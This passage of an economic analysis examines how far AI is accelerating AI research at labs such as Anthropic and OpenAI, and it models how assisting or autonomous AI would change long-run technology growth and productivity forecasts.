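| "Leads" | 26% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| "Collaborates" or "leads" | 90% | 100 | 370 |

The middle row gives the most sensible estimate of α, though it is a little high because supervision takes time. If supervising a task takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, α is closer to 23 per cent. The bottom row is not useful as a forecast, since people still closely direct most of the work in that row.

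Anthropic noted when it published the index that its own models made the ratings. This matters most at the border between levels 3 and 4, because nearly two-thirds of the work is at level 3 and a slightly generous rater could move much of it to level 4.

OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even among shorter tasks, those of four to eight hours, more than half of the ones agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome.

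OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Putting X = 3.1 L into the labour equation would make research effort 4.1 times what people achieve alone, but that equation applies only if AI can do at least 76 per cent of the tasks. If that share, α, is 26 per cent (Anthropic's figure, used here for illustration) and σ = 0.5, the same agents raise research effort to only 1.8 times what people achieve alone, and a thousand times as many agents would hardly add to it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

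An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research phases and found that output in every phase had grown since January, but that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, partly because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

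### How much faster each researcher works

If AI mostly assists, M is the more useful number, but it is also the easier one to exaggerate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

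In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration also uses a fourfold gain, taken from a similar survey. This works out to 9 per cent per point of capability, against the 15 per cent that a self-sustaining loop needs.

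Such answers confuse speed with value. In its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) explains that people with AI take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. For example, Anthropic reports that in April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. No one would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of research. Speed measures can also understate AI's value, because they miss valuable work that only became possible with AI.

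In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey cited in it was little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Controlled trials should settle this, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in a February update that its estimate of how much AI speeds up software developers was probably a lower bound. Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, or to submit the tasks where they expected the largest gains. Lower pay in the second study, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. So the surveys probably overstate M and the trials probably understate it, and the gap between their estimates is wide.

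### An outside look at Anthropic

The best evidence on the combined effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October a small team reviewed the company's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Training compute had not grown any faster, so it could not explain the change. METR judged overall that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and perhaps anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto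 freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where one would expect AI to improve fastest, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

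If computing power and better algorithms each supplied half of the old pace of progress, and the contribution of computing power hasn't changed, a pace 1.9 times the old one means that algorithmic progress is now 2.8 times as fast as it was. Without AI's 80 per cent of the extra progress, it would be about 1.4 times as fast. AI has then roughly doubled research effort if λ is 1, and raised it further if λ is lower.

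At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI that could do 30 per cent of a lab's tasks alone would double the lab's research effort. A tool that automated nothing but made every researcher twice as productive would have the same effect. The growth rate would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them, but they lead to very different futures if α, the share of tasks AI can do alone, keeps rising.

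In interviews, Anthropic staff told METR that research there moves forward mainly through people working with AI, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

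Staff also told METR, in informal polls, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. But a 12-fold gain for each person is more compatible with a doubling of research effort than it looks. If the lab splits its budget as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, with 59 per cent going to computing power, and σ between computing power and labour is 1, making labour 12 times as productive raises research effort only 2.8-fold. At σ = 0.5, research effort could hardly more than double. Either the staff exaggerate, or experiments have become the constraint, or, most probably, both are partly true.

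METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the work and has little confidence in that finding. Outsiders can't check it because, according to METR, Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to take out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible but also convenient for the company. METR's report is still better than self-reporting, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

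### The work that still needs people

If research tasks are complements, work should pile up at the ones AI does badly. Anthropic expected human review of code to become the constraint once Claude wrote code faster than people could read it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this had already happened inside the company.

AI helps even with code review. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and a retrospective test suggested it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. This supports Coey's objection to Jones and Tonetti that better machines can also speed up the bottleneck tasks. The bottleneck remains, though, because someone still has to take responsibility for the bugs the reviewer misses.

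Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern outside the AI companies. AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but raised releases of software by only 30 per cent. We would expect this if tasks are complements, because writing more code doesn't test it, decide what users need or get it approved. But the result isn't evidence for a particular σ. It fits σ = 0.5 if coding makes up 36 per cent of the work, and σ = 1 if coding makes up 25 per cent. The gap may also have causes unrelated to σ. AI may encourage people to save many small changes instead of one large one, and new projects may take time to reach a release.

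In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. This looks like the lab in the first section, which had plenty of code and too little judgement. However, the study had only two cases, and the judges had already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them hard to please. It also shows only that the agents' judgement was inadequate, and leaves open whether enough engineering could make up for it.

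AI's judgement may be improving too. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had made a poor choice, and asked several models what they would have done next. A model released in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. These results don't establish that AI has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. The improvement between models is more informative, and it matters for whether α can ever reach 1.

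All of this evidence is about software and AI. A much-discussed 2024 study of AI in materials discovery seemed to extend it to laboratory science, but MIT, where the study's author was a student, has said it has no confidence in the paper.

### Why easy gains can look like autonomy

Agents sometimes improve algorithms by themselves, so they are more than tools that multiply people's output, but they don't fully replace people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe this in-between case in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, where improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples given time, while a robot picks faster and more cheaply but only up to a certain height.

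Write q for the share of improvements that agents can reach, x_H and x_A for the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A for the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar. Then

share of improvements left = q e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−q) e^(−r_H x_H)

Both people and agents reduce the first term, which is the low fruit. Only people reduce the second.

Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The lab should spend on agents first, until they have found a third of all the improvements, which is five-sixths of what they can reach. After that, a dollar spent on people finds more. By then the agents have found about twice as much as people would have found for the same money, which is 16 per cent of the improvements. If the lab then spends the same sum again, it will find another 11 per cent by spending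 it on people, or another 6 per cent by spending it on agents.

An evaluation that stopped after the first round would therefore make the agents look more autonomous than they are. Cunningham and Shetty write that an agent might do as well as a person does in a week, but running it twice doesn't produce two weeks of work. In one passage they estimate that agents in March 2026 could do about a week of professional work, and in another around a month, and they describe the evidence as very loose.

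How much an AI agent can speed up code depends as much on how optimised the code already is as on the agent. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The AI result is impressive, but nobody had already optimised that code. In the NanoGPT speed competition, where people had already made dozens of improvements, two improvements from AI cut the training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Muon, a new optimiser that people devised, had cut it by 21 per cent.

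Agents can still find improvements that experts overlooked. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training code that he had tuned himself. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11 per cent. He considered the gains real but not groundbreaking.

In the tool and labour equations, better AI speeds up research for as long as it is in use. In this model, each new generation of agents instead produces a one-time jump, after which people go on removing the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as before. The jump leaves the lab permanently ahead but doesn't keep it moving faster. Frequent releases could make a series of jumps look like steady acceleration. That acceleration would sustain itself only if each generation could reach enough new improvements to make the next generation better by a larger amount.

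It also means that what the agents would achieve alone and what the people would achieve alone sum to more than they achieve together, because people would have made some of the easy discoveries themselves. A statistic such as "AI wrote 80 per cent of the code" can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much slower the lab would be without AI.

Cunningham and Shetty leave out AI that helps people make discoveries faster, which METR says is most of what happens at Anthropic. They also assume that a human discovery never opens up new easy discoveries for AI agents, although they think this happens in practice. Both choices bias the model against lasting acceleration.

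METR's index offers a rough test, because one-off jumps and a lasting speed-up would produce different patterns in the scores. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased models rules out a single step. Those models finished training within a few months of each other, between July and October 2026, so a rapid series of jumps remains possible. A long gap between AI models would give the clearest evidence, because the apple-picking model implies that progress falls back to its old pace during such a gap. Further tests of the AI models may not settle the question, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities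 are getting harder to measure.

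## How much acceleration is left if AI only assists researchers?

A one-off jump and a lasting speed-up can look alike for years, but over decades they produce very different levels of technology. To compare them, suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, the values Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, and research effort grows 6 per cent a year. Without AI, technology grows 2 per cent a year. All rates compound continuously.

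With these values, the cube of the technology level rises in proportion to all the research ever done. Because research effort has been growing at 6 per cent a year, all past research equals only about 17 years of work at today's pace.

### An assistant that improves once

Suppose an AI assistant arrives that makes every researcher M times as productive, and then never gets any better. Growth jumps from 2 per cent to 2M per cent at once. After t years it is

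g = 2M / (M − (M−1) e^(−0.06t)) per cent

| Years after arrival | Growth, M = 2 | Growth, M = 10 | Growth, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20% | 200% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 29.6% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

In the long run, the level of technology is M^(1/3) times what it would otherwise have been, or 1.26 times for M = 2, 2.15 times for M = 10 and 4.64 times for M = 100. Growth returns to 2 per cent in every case.

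A better assistant mostly makes the gains arrive sooner. If it multiplies researchers' output by 100 (M = 100), they do about 100 years of work at the old pace in the first year, adding to the 17 years' worth already done. This multiplies total research by seven and nearly doubles technology, but it also uses up the easier ideas, and growth falls below 30 per cent within the year. After 20 years, growth is only 0.4 percentage points higher than with an assistant that doubles output.

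The decay is slow for a weak assistant. At M = 2, only about half of the eventual 26 per cent gain has arrived after ten years.

The acceleration is slower still if researchers take time to adopt the tool. If an assistant that doubles output raises research effort steadily over 20 years, growth climbs to 2.9 per cent and then falls, and the final gain is the same 26 per cent. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give a reason to expect such a delay. In their model, better AI helps science more when a larger share of scientists are experts in using it, so training could keep raising growth after the tool itself had stopped improving.

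### An assistant that keeps improving

Now suppose the assistant has no effect at first but raises each researcher's output by a further 10 per cent every year, without limit. Research effort grows 16 per cent a year instead of 6, so long-run growth is 16/3, or 5.3 per cent. Growth reaches 4.0 per cent after ten years and 5.0 per cent after 20.

The one-off tenfold assistant also gives 4.0 per cent growth after ten years, so an economist could not tell from that year's figure alone whether growth was rising towards 5.3 per cent or falling back to 2 per cent.

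The higher growth lasts only if the assistant keeps speeding up every part of a researcher's work, which becomes hard to believe after a few decades. After 50 years, each researcher would do as much as 148 unaided ones, and a task that once took an eight-hour day would take about three minutes. If someone still had to spend half an hour on the task, understanding the problem and checking the result, each researcher could never do more than 16 times as much as an unaided one. The assistant would reach that limit after about 28 years. Technology would end up about 2.5 times higher than without the assistant, and growth would return to 2 per cent.

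An assistant can escape this limit only by cutting the human time per task towards zero, at which point it is hard to distinguish from AI that does the task alone.

### An assistant that helps with only part of the work

In the more realistic version, AI improves at the same 10 per cent a year but helps with only 90 per cent of research tasks, and people do the rest as they always have. The assumed elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5.

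The gap makes little difference at first. After ten years growth is 3.7 per cent, against 4.0 per cent with an assistant that helps with every task. But as the assisted tasks get quicker, the share of researchers' time spent on them falls from 90 per cent to 77 per cent after 20 years and 42 per cent after 50. Only that share benefits from further improvements, so growth peaks at about 4.4 per cent in the third decade and then declines.

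The ceiling on research effort is 100 times what people achieve alone, so technology ends up 4.64 times higher, the same as if a single improvement had made everyone 100 times as productive at once. The assistant's steady improvement raises the level of technology over more than a century, but not its long-run growth rate. If the assistant helps with only half of the tasks, growth peaks at 2.9 per cent and technology ends up 1.59 times higher.

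An AI that only assists researchers can raise growth for decades without changing the long-run rate. With 90 per cent of tasks assisted, growth is still 3.7 per cent after 50 years, nearly double the old rate, so the long-run result may be of little use to a forecaster who cares about the next 30 years.

### AI that adds researchers

Suppose AI systems join the workforce as researchers, so that total research effort grows 30 per cent a year while the number of human researchers still grows 6 per cent. Long-run growth is then 30/3, or 10 per cent, and growth passes 8 per cent within ten years. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) similarly models AI in research as a separate class of autonomous workers whose level is set outside the model.

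AI labour grows independently of research here, so advances in technology do not speed up its growth. If the number of AI researchers stopped rising faster than the number of people, growth would fall back to 2 per cent.

In another scenario, AI does all the research, and each 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the amount it does by 4 per cent, on top of 6 per cent growth from additional machines. The 4 per cent figure is close to the 4.13 that Jones and Tonetti use for machines in private business. Growth reaches 5.0 per cent after ten years and 29 per cent after 20, and technology becomes infinite after 23 years.

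If the response were 2 per cent instead of 4, growth would settle at 6 per cent. The response has to exceed β/λ, which is 3 here, to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

| What AI does | Growth after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes researchers 10 times as productive, once | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Improves 10% a year, helps with all tasks | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
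| Improves 10% a year, helps with 90% of tasks | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 2% |
| Adds researchers, total effort up 30% a year | 8.3% | 9.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Does all research and improves with technology | 5.0% | 29% | – | Infinite after 23 years |

After ten years, the economy heading for an explosion is growing more slowly than the one heading for a steady 10 per cent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about AI development in general, using a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. A system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid even if the number never reaches 1. The nearest equivalent in the example is 4/3, which is the response of AI research to technology (4) divided by 3. It is zero if the number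 of AI researchers is set outside the model.

### Why the share of tasks has to keep expanding

The last two rows of the table are also possible only if AI can do nearly all research tasks alone. If total effort grows 30 per cent a year and the human workforce grows 6 per cent, the labour equation holds only if AI can do 91 per cent of tasks after ten years and 99 per cent after 20 years.

Suppose autonomous AI gets stuck at 90 per cent of tasks, with σ still at 0.5. The same hundredfold ceiling then applies, however many AI researchers there are. Instead of exploding, growth returns to 2 per cent and technology ends up 4.64 times higher, just as with an assistant that helps with 90 per cent of the work. Full autonomy on a fixed set of tasks therefore has the same long-run effect as assistance on that set. Autonomy may still matter a great deal in the meantime, because an autonomous AI reaches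 the ceiling sooner if it is cheap to copy.

Growth stays higher only if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking. Under the long-run formula from Aghion and colleagues' model, with σ = 0.5, AI has to take over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year to sustain 5.3 per cent growth, and 12 per cent a year to sustain 10 per cent growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in the US economy has been 1.7 per cent a year since 1950. If automation at that pace came on top of the 2 per cent baseline growth, growth would be 3.1 per cent, though the baseline probably already includes some of the effect. In AI research, automation may be fast enough that human tasks are not the main limit, since Tadepalli found that slow growth in AI efficiency was the more likely bottleneck.

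Assistance also matters more if the human workforce stops growing. With a fixed number of researchers and no AI, growth in the example falls to 0.5 per cent after 50 years. An assistant that gives a one-off tenfold boost raises that figure only to 0.65 per cent, while one that improved 10 per cent a year on every task would hold growth at 3.3 per cent.

### Other values of λ and β

In the next table, research effort still grows at 6 per cent while the two parameters vary. The row with β = 0.8 uses the value that Davidson's 2023 settings imply for software.

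| λ and β | Growth without AI | Final gain from a one-off tenfold assistant | Assistant improving 10% a year | AI researchers, effort up 30% a year | Response needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2.0% | 2.15 times | 5.3% | 10% | 3 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 1.0% | 1.47 times | 2.7% | 5% | 6 |
| 0.75 and 2.4 | 1.9% | 2.05 times | 5.0% | 9.4% | 3.2 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 7.5% | 17.8 times | 20% | 37.5% | 0.8 |

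In every row, the improving assistant multiplies long-run growth by 16/6, or about 2.7, and the additional AI researchers multiply it by five. A one-off assistant gives only a level gain, since β is positive in every row. These conclusions hold for any plausible λ and β.

The size of the level gain depends heavily on the parameter values, ranging from 47 per cent to almost eighteenfold. It can be very large in software and modest in the economy as a whole. Whether growth explodes is just as sensitive to these values. With λ at 0.5 and β at 3, the self-improving AI that gave infinite technology after 23 years would instead give steady growth of 3 per cent.

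The long-run results depend on λ and β only through their ratio. If λ were 0.5 and β 1.5, instead of 1 and 3, growth without AI would still be 2 per cent and the other long-run results would also be the same, but the path would differ. A tenfold assistant would at first raise growth to 6.3 per cent instead of 20 per cent, but growth would still be 3.2 per cent after 20 years. Researchers would duplicate more of each other's work, so they would use up the easy ideas more slowly.

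*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives numbers for the most optimistic case. It sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, with human research effort growing 4 per cent a year and technology 1.25 per cent. If effective research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human effort, technology rises about 50-fold within a decade, or more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

Now suppose, in the same equation, that people keep a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.5. Even if unlimited AI for the other nine-tenths arrived on the first day, technology would rise 2.8-fold in the decade. That is about 83 years of progress at the old rate, which is a large acceleration but less than a third of the original 300 years. If people kept half of the tasks, technology would rise 1.33-fold, or about 23 years' worth.

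### What studies of assistants suggest

The closest published estimate of the lasting gain from AI that assists researchers is 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year, from Besiroglu and colleagues. It is based on two kinds of computer-vision research, image classification and object detection. Growth would be 1.6 to 1.8 per cent a year if all research came to depend on computing as much as image classification does, and 3.1 to 3.9 per cent if it came to depend on computing as much as object detection does.

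The gain lasts only because σ is assumed to be 1, and it is small when λ = 1 and β = 3. With those values, raising the share of research budgets that goes to equipment from 5 per cent to a third would increase growth from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent.

Assistance can also have drawbacks that a simple multiplier leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) models AI that condenses existing knowledge while people do all the recombining that produces new ideas. Faster AI progress raises long-run growth in this model, as it does for the improving assistant. But condensing knowledge can filter out information that would have been valuable later, so faster AI progress can slow innovation at intermediate levels of knowledge. The paper calls this an "AI trap".

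The best direct comparison between AI assistants and autonomous AI comes from consulting, data analysis and management tasks rather than research. In the experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), access to an AI model raised people's base earnings per minute by 81 per cent and the expert-rated quality of their work by 0.34 standard deviations. When the models worked alone, the quality of their output rose steadily with the computing power behind them. When people used the same models as assistants, quality stayed flat from one generation to the next, apparently because users stopped once the work was good enough.

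If research followed the same pattern, AI assistance would resemble a one-off productivity gain. An 81 per cent gain in output per researcher would raise growth to 3.6 per cent at first and eventually leave technology 22 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The experiment gives only limited support for that reading. The participants used plain chatbots with few tools, and the flat result concerns quality, so later models might still have made people faster. Researchers also have more reason than the participants to keep improving an answer that is already good enough, since a slightly better experiment can decide whether a project succeeds.

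## Why do modest forecasts of AI's economic effect leave out research?

In the last section's example, a tool that doubled every researcher's output immediately raised growth by two percentage points. Economists who forecast AI's effect on the whole economy usually expect a much smaller gain from all its uses combined. According to Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), predictions for the next decade run from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year, although Haskel and Corrado cite one as high as 3.5. The low forecasts mostly leave research out, partly because the formula behind them has no term for it.

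### Acemoglu's formula

The lowest figure comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first draft April 2024). Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates savings in one part of an economy to the output of the whole. If a task accounts for 5 per cent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5 per cent more with the same resources. The total gain is the share of the economy that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving.

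Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split those two quantities into four and compare Acemoglu's values with their own.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% |
| Labour costs that AI saves in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
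| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

In Acemoglu's column, AI affects 4.6% of GDP (19.9% × 23%) and cuts the cost of that part by 15.4% (27% × 57%), which gives a gain of 0.70% over ten years. The draft's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the gain at no more than 0.71%. Acemoglu thinks even that may be too high, because the early studies measured tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller gains on tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

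The method doesn't need an elasticity of substitution, σ, because σ hardly changes the result when AI makes a small part of the economy a little cheaper. With Acemoglu's numbers, a full calculation gives 0.73 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 0.83 per cent at σ = 2. In most models of research σ decides the outcome, but here the share of the economy that AI affects matters much more. Even if AI did all the affected tasks at no cost, the formula would give only 4.6 per cent over ten years.

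The formula counts research only as a cost. If AI lets a drug company do the same research with fewer chemists, the formula counts the saved salaries like savings in any other job. If the company instead keeps its chemists and they find more drugs with AI, the formula leaves out the extra drugs.

Acemoglu considers the possibility that AI will change the process of science but sets it aside because "large-scale advances of this sort do not seem likely" within ten years, as quoted in the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*. His reason is compatible with a large effect later. His argument about hard tasks also supports his view that such advances are unlikely within the decade, since choosing a good research question has no objective measure of success. The essay objects that science is probably the most important channel for AI's economic effect.

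### Larger inputs, same omission

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu but get a gain almost ten times as large. The first row accounts for about a threefold difference, because they use a study of the abilities a job requires, whereas Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of individual tasks. They get the 50 per cent in the second row by assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22 per cent a year, which makes AI worth using for more tasks. For the third row, they include a study in which programmers worked 56 per cent faster with AI, which Acemoglu left out because he thought its task was too narrow. Using the lowest published value for every input gives a gain of 0.07 points a year, and using the highest gives 1.24.

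Modest forecasts also compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 percentage points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. These comparisons may unintentionally include some gains from research, because electricity and computers helped researchers too.

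Philippe Aghion also co-wrote the 2017 paper in which automated research can lead to a singularity. He and Bunel leave that mechanism out of their estimate of 0.68, which they therefore call a possible lower bound, though they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gain. They expect AI's help with new ideas to raise the growth rate permanently, but say the size of the effect is hard to quantify and its timing is highly uncertain. A permanent rise would require AI to keep making research more productive.

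Institutions that publish forecasts have mostly left out research too. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, combines measured gains on individual tasks with estimates of which industries AI affects and how fast they will adopt it. It then adds up the effects using a model of how industries buy from each other. In the results, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The range is 0.3 to 0.9 in the abstract of a later version, quoted by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

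The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress its economic forecasts, expects faster productivity growth as more people use generative AI (CBO 2026). AEI, a US think tank, reports that the boost in CBO's forecast is 0.1 points. Quartz quotes CBO as expecting the AI applications now in use to "improve business efficiency and the organization of work". That phrase describes cheaper production and doesn't mention discoveries. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost, though he doubts anybody can know.

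The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's formula and adds a timetable for adoption. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses the same task data as Acemoglu but finds that AI could affect 40 per cent of GDP. Most of the difference comes from tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent. Acemoglu treats these as 50 per cent and excludes them, whereas Arnon counts them at 70 per cent. He estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and will add 0.2 at its peak in 2032, after which companies run out of new tasks to use it for. He projects that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. Arnon says these estimates leave out AI's effect on innovation.

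Jonathan Haskel, of Imperial College London, instead treats AI partly as a product of investment in software research and other intangible assets. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to an announcement of one of his talks from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

| Forecast | AI's contribution, points a year | Does it count faster research? |
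|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | No, because of the ten-year horizon |
| CBO | 0.1 | Not in its description of the gains |
| Arnon | About 0.15 to 2035 | No, listed as a limitation |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | No, built from savings on existing tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | No, hence "lower bound" |
| Haskel, United States | Up to 1 | Partly, through software research |

Haskel's figure is for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate from computer vision counts only research and would add about another percentage point, but it depends on their assumption that σ is 1.

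These gains are small only compared with those in the models of research. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which US productivity grows 2.5 per cent a year for five years, up from 1.8 per cent over the last decade. That increase of 0.7 points is about the same size as Aghion and Bunel's estimate. If employment stayed full, the federal deficit in 2035 would be 3.7 per cent of GDP instead of 6.2 per cent.

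Lack of data is another reason for the omission. The studies behind Arnon's estimate of cost savings measured customer service, job interviews, writing, programming and consulting. Each had a clear outcome, such as how many customers a worker helped or how quickly someone wrote a program. An equivalent study of discoveries would have to wait until researchers knew which discoveries were valuable.

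### Does research matter enough to include?

Forecasters could leave out research if it contributed little to growth, and Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that its contribution is fairly small. From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew about 1.9 per cent a year, of which 0.8 percentage points came from growth in total factor productivity. Official US statistics attribute about 0.2 points to research that private companies paid for. Another study attributes about a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity to public research, or another 0.2 points. Research therefore accounted for about 0.4 points, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity but only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Additional equipment accounted for about half of labour productivity growth, and better management, practice and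 the spread of existing knowledge accounted for much of the rest.

Epoch concludes that AI will add more to output by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing research. If the economy had 1 per cent more labour, output would rise by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times as much as Epoch expects from 1 per cent more research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 1 per cent more research would raise output by only about 0.3 per cent.

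It also expects AI to take over research relatively late. Of 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, Epoch judged that AI could do six with abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do all of these tasks could already do many jobs that are more routine.

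Epoch accepts that AI which could do all research, and did nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That is several times the highest figure in the table, so Epoch's argument does not support leaving research out of a long-run forecast.

The one-fifth figure is also probably too low. Companies buy more equipment partly because technology has improved, but Epoch's calculation attributes all of that equipment to investment. In a standard growth model, dividing the 0.4 points by labour's 0.6 share corrects for this and gives 0.67 points, or about a third of labour productivity growth. Similarly, the OECD paper's 0.25 to 0.6 points for total factor productivity become 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity.

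A more important problem is that Epoch compares equal percentage increases, although 1 per cent of all workers is far more people than 1 per cent of researchers. By its own estimate, the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Suppose AI companies can supply only enough AI to match today's researchers. If it all goes into research, research effort doubles and output eventually rises by about 9 per cent, or by 23 per cent at the higher figure of 0.3. If it goes into the rest of the economy, labour rises by 5 per cent and output by about 3 per cent.

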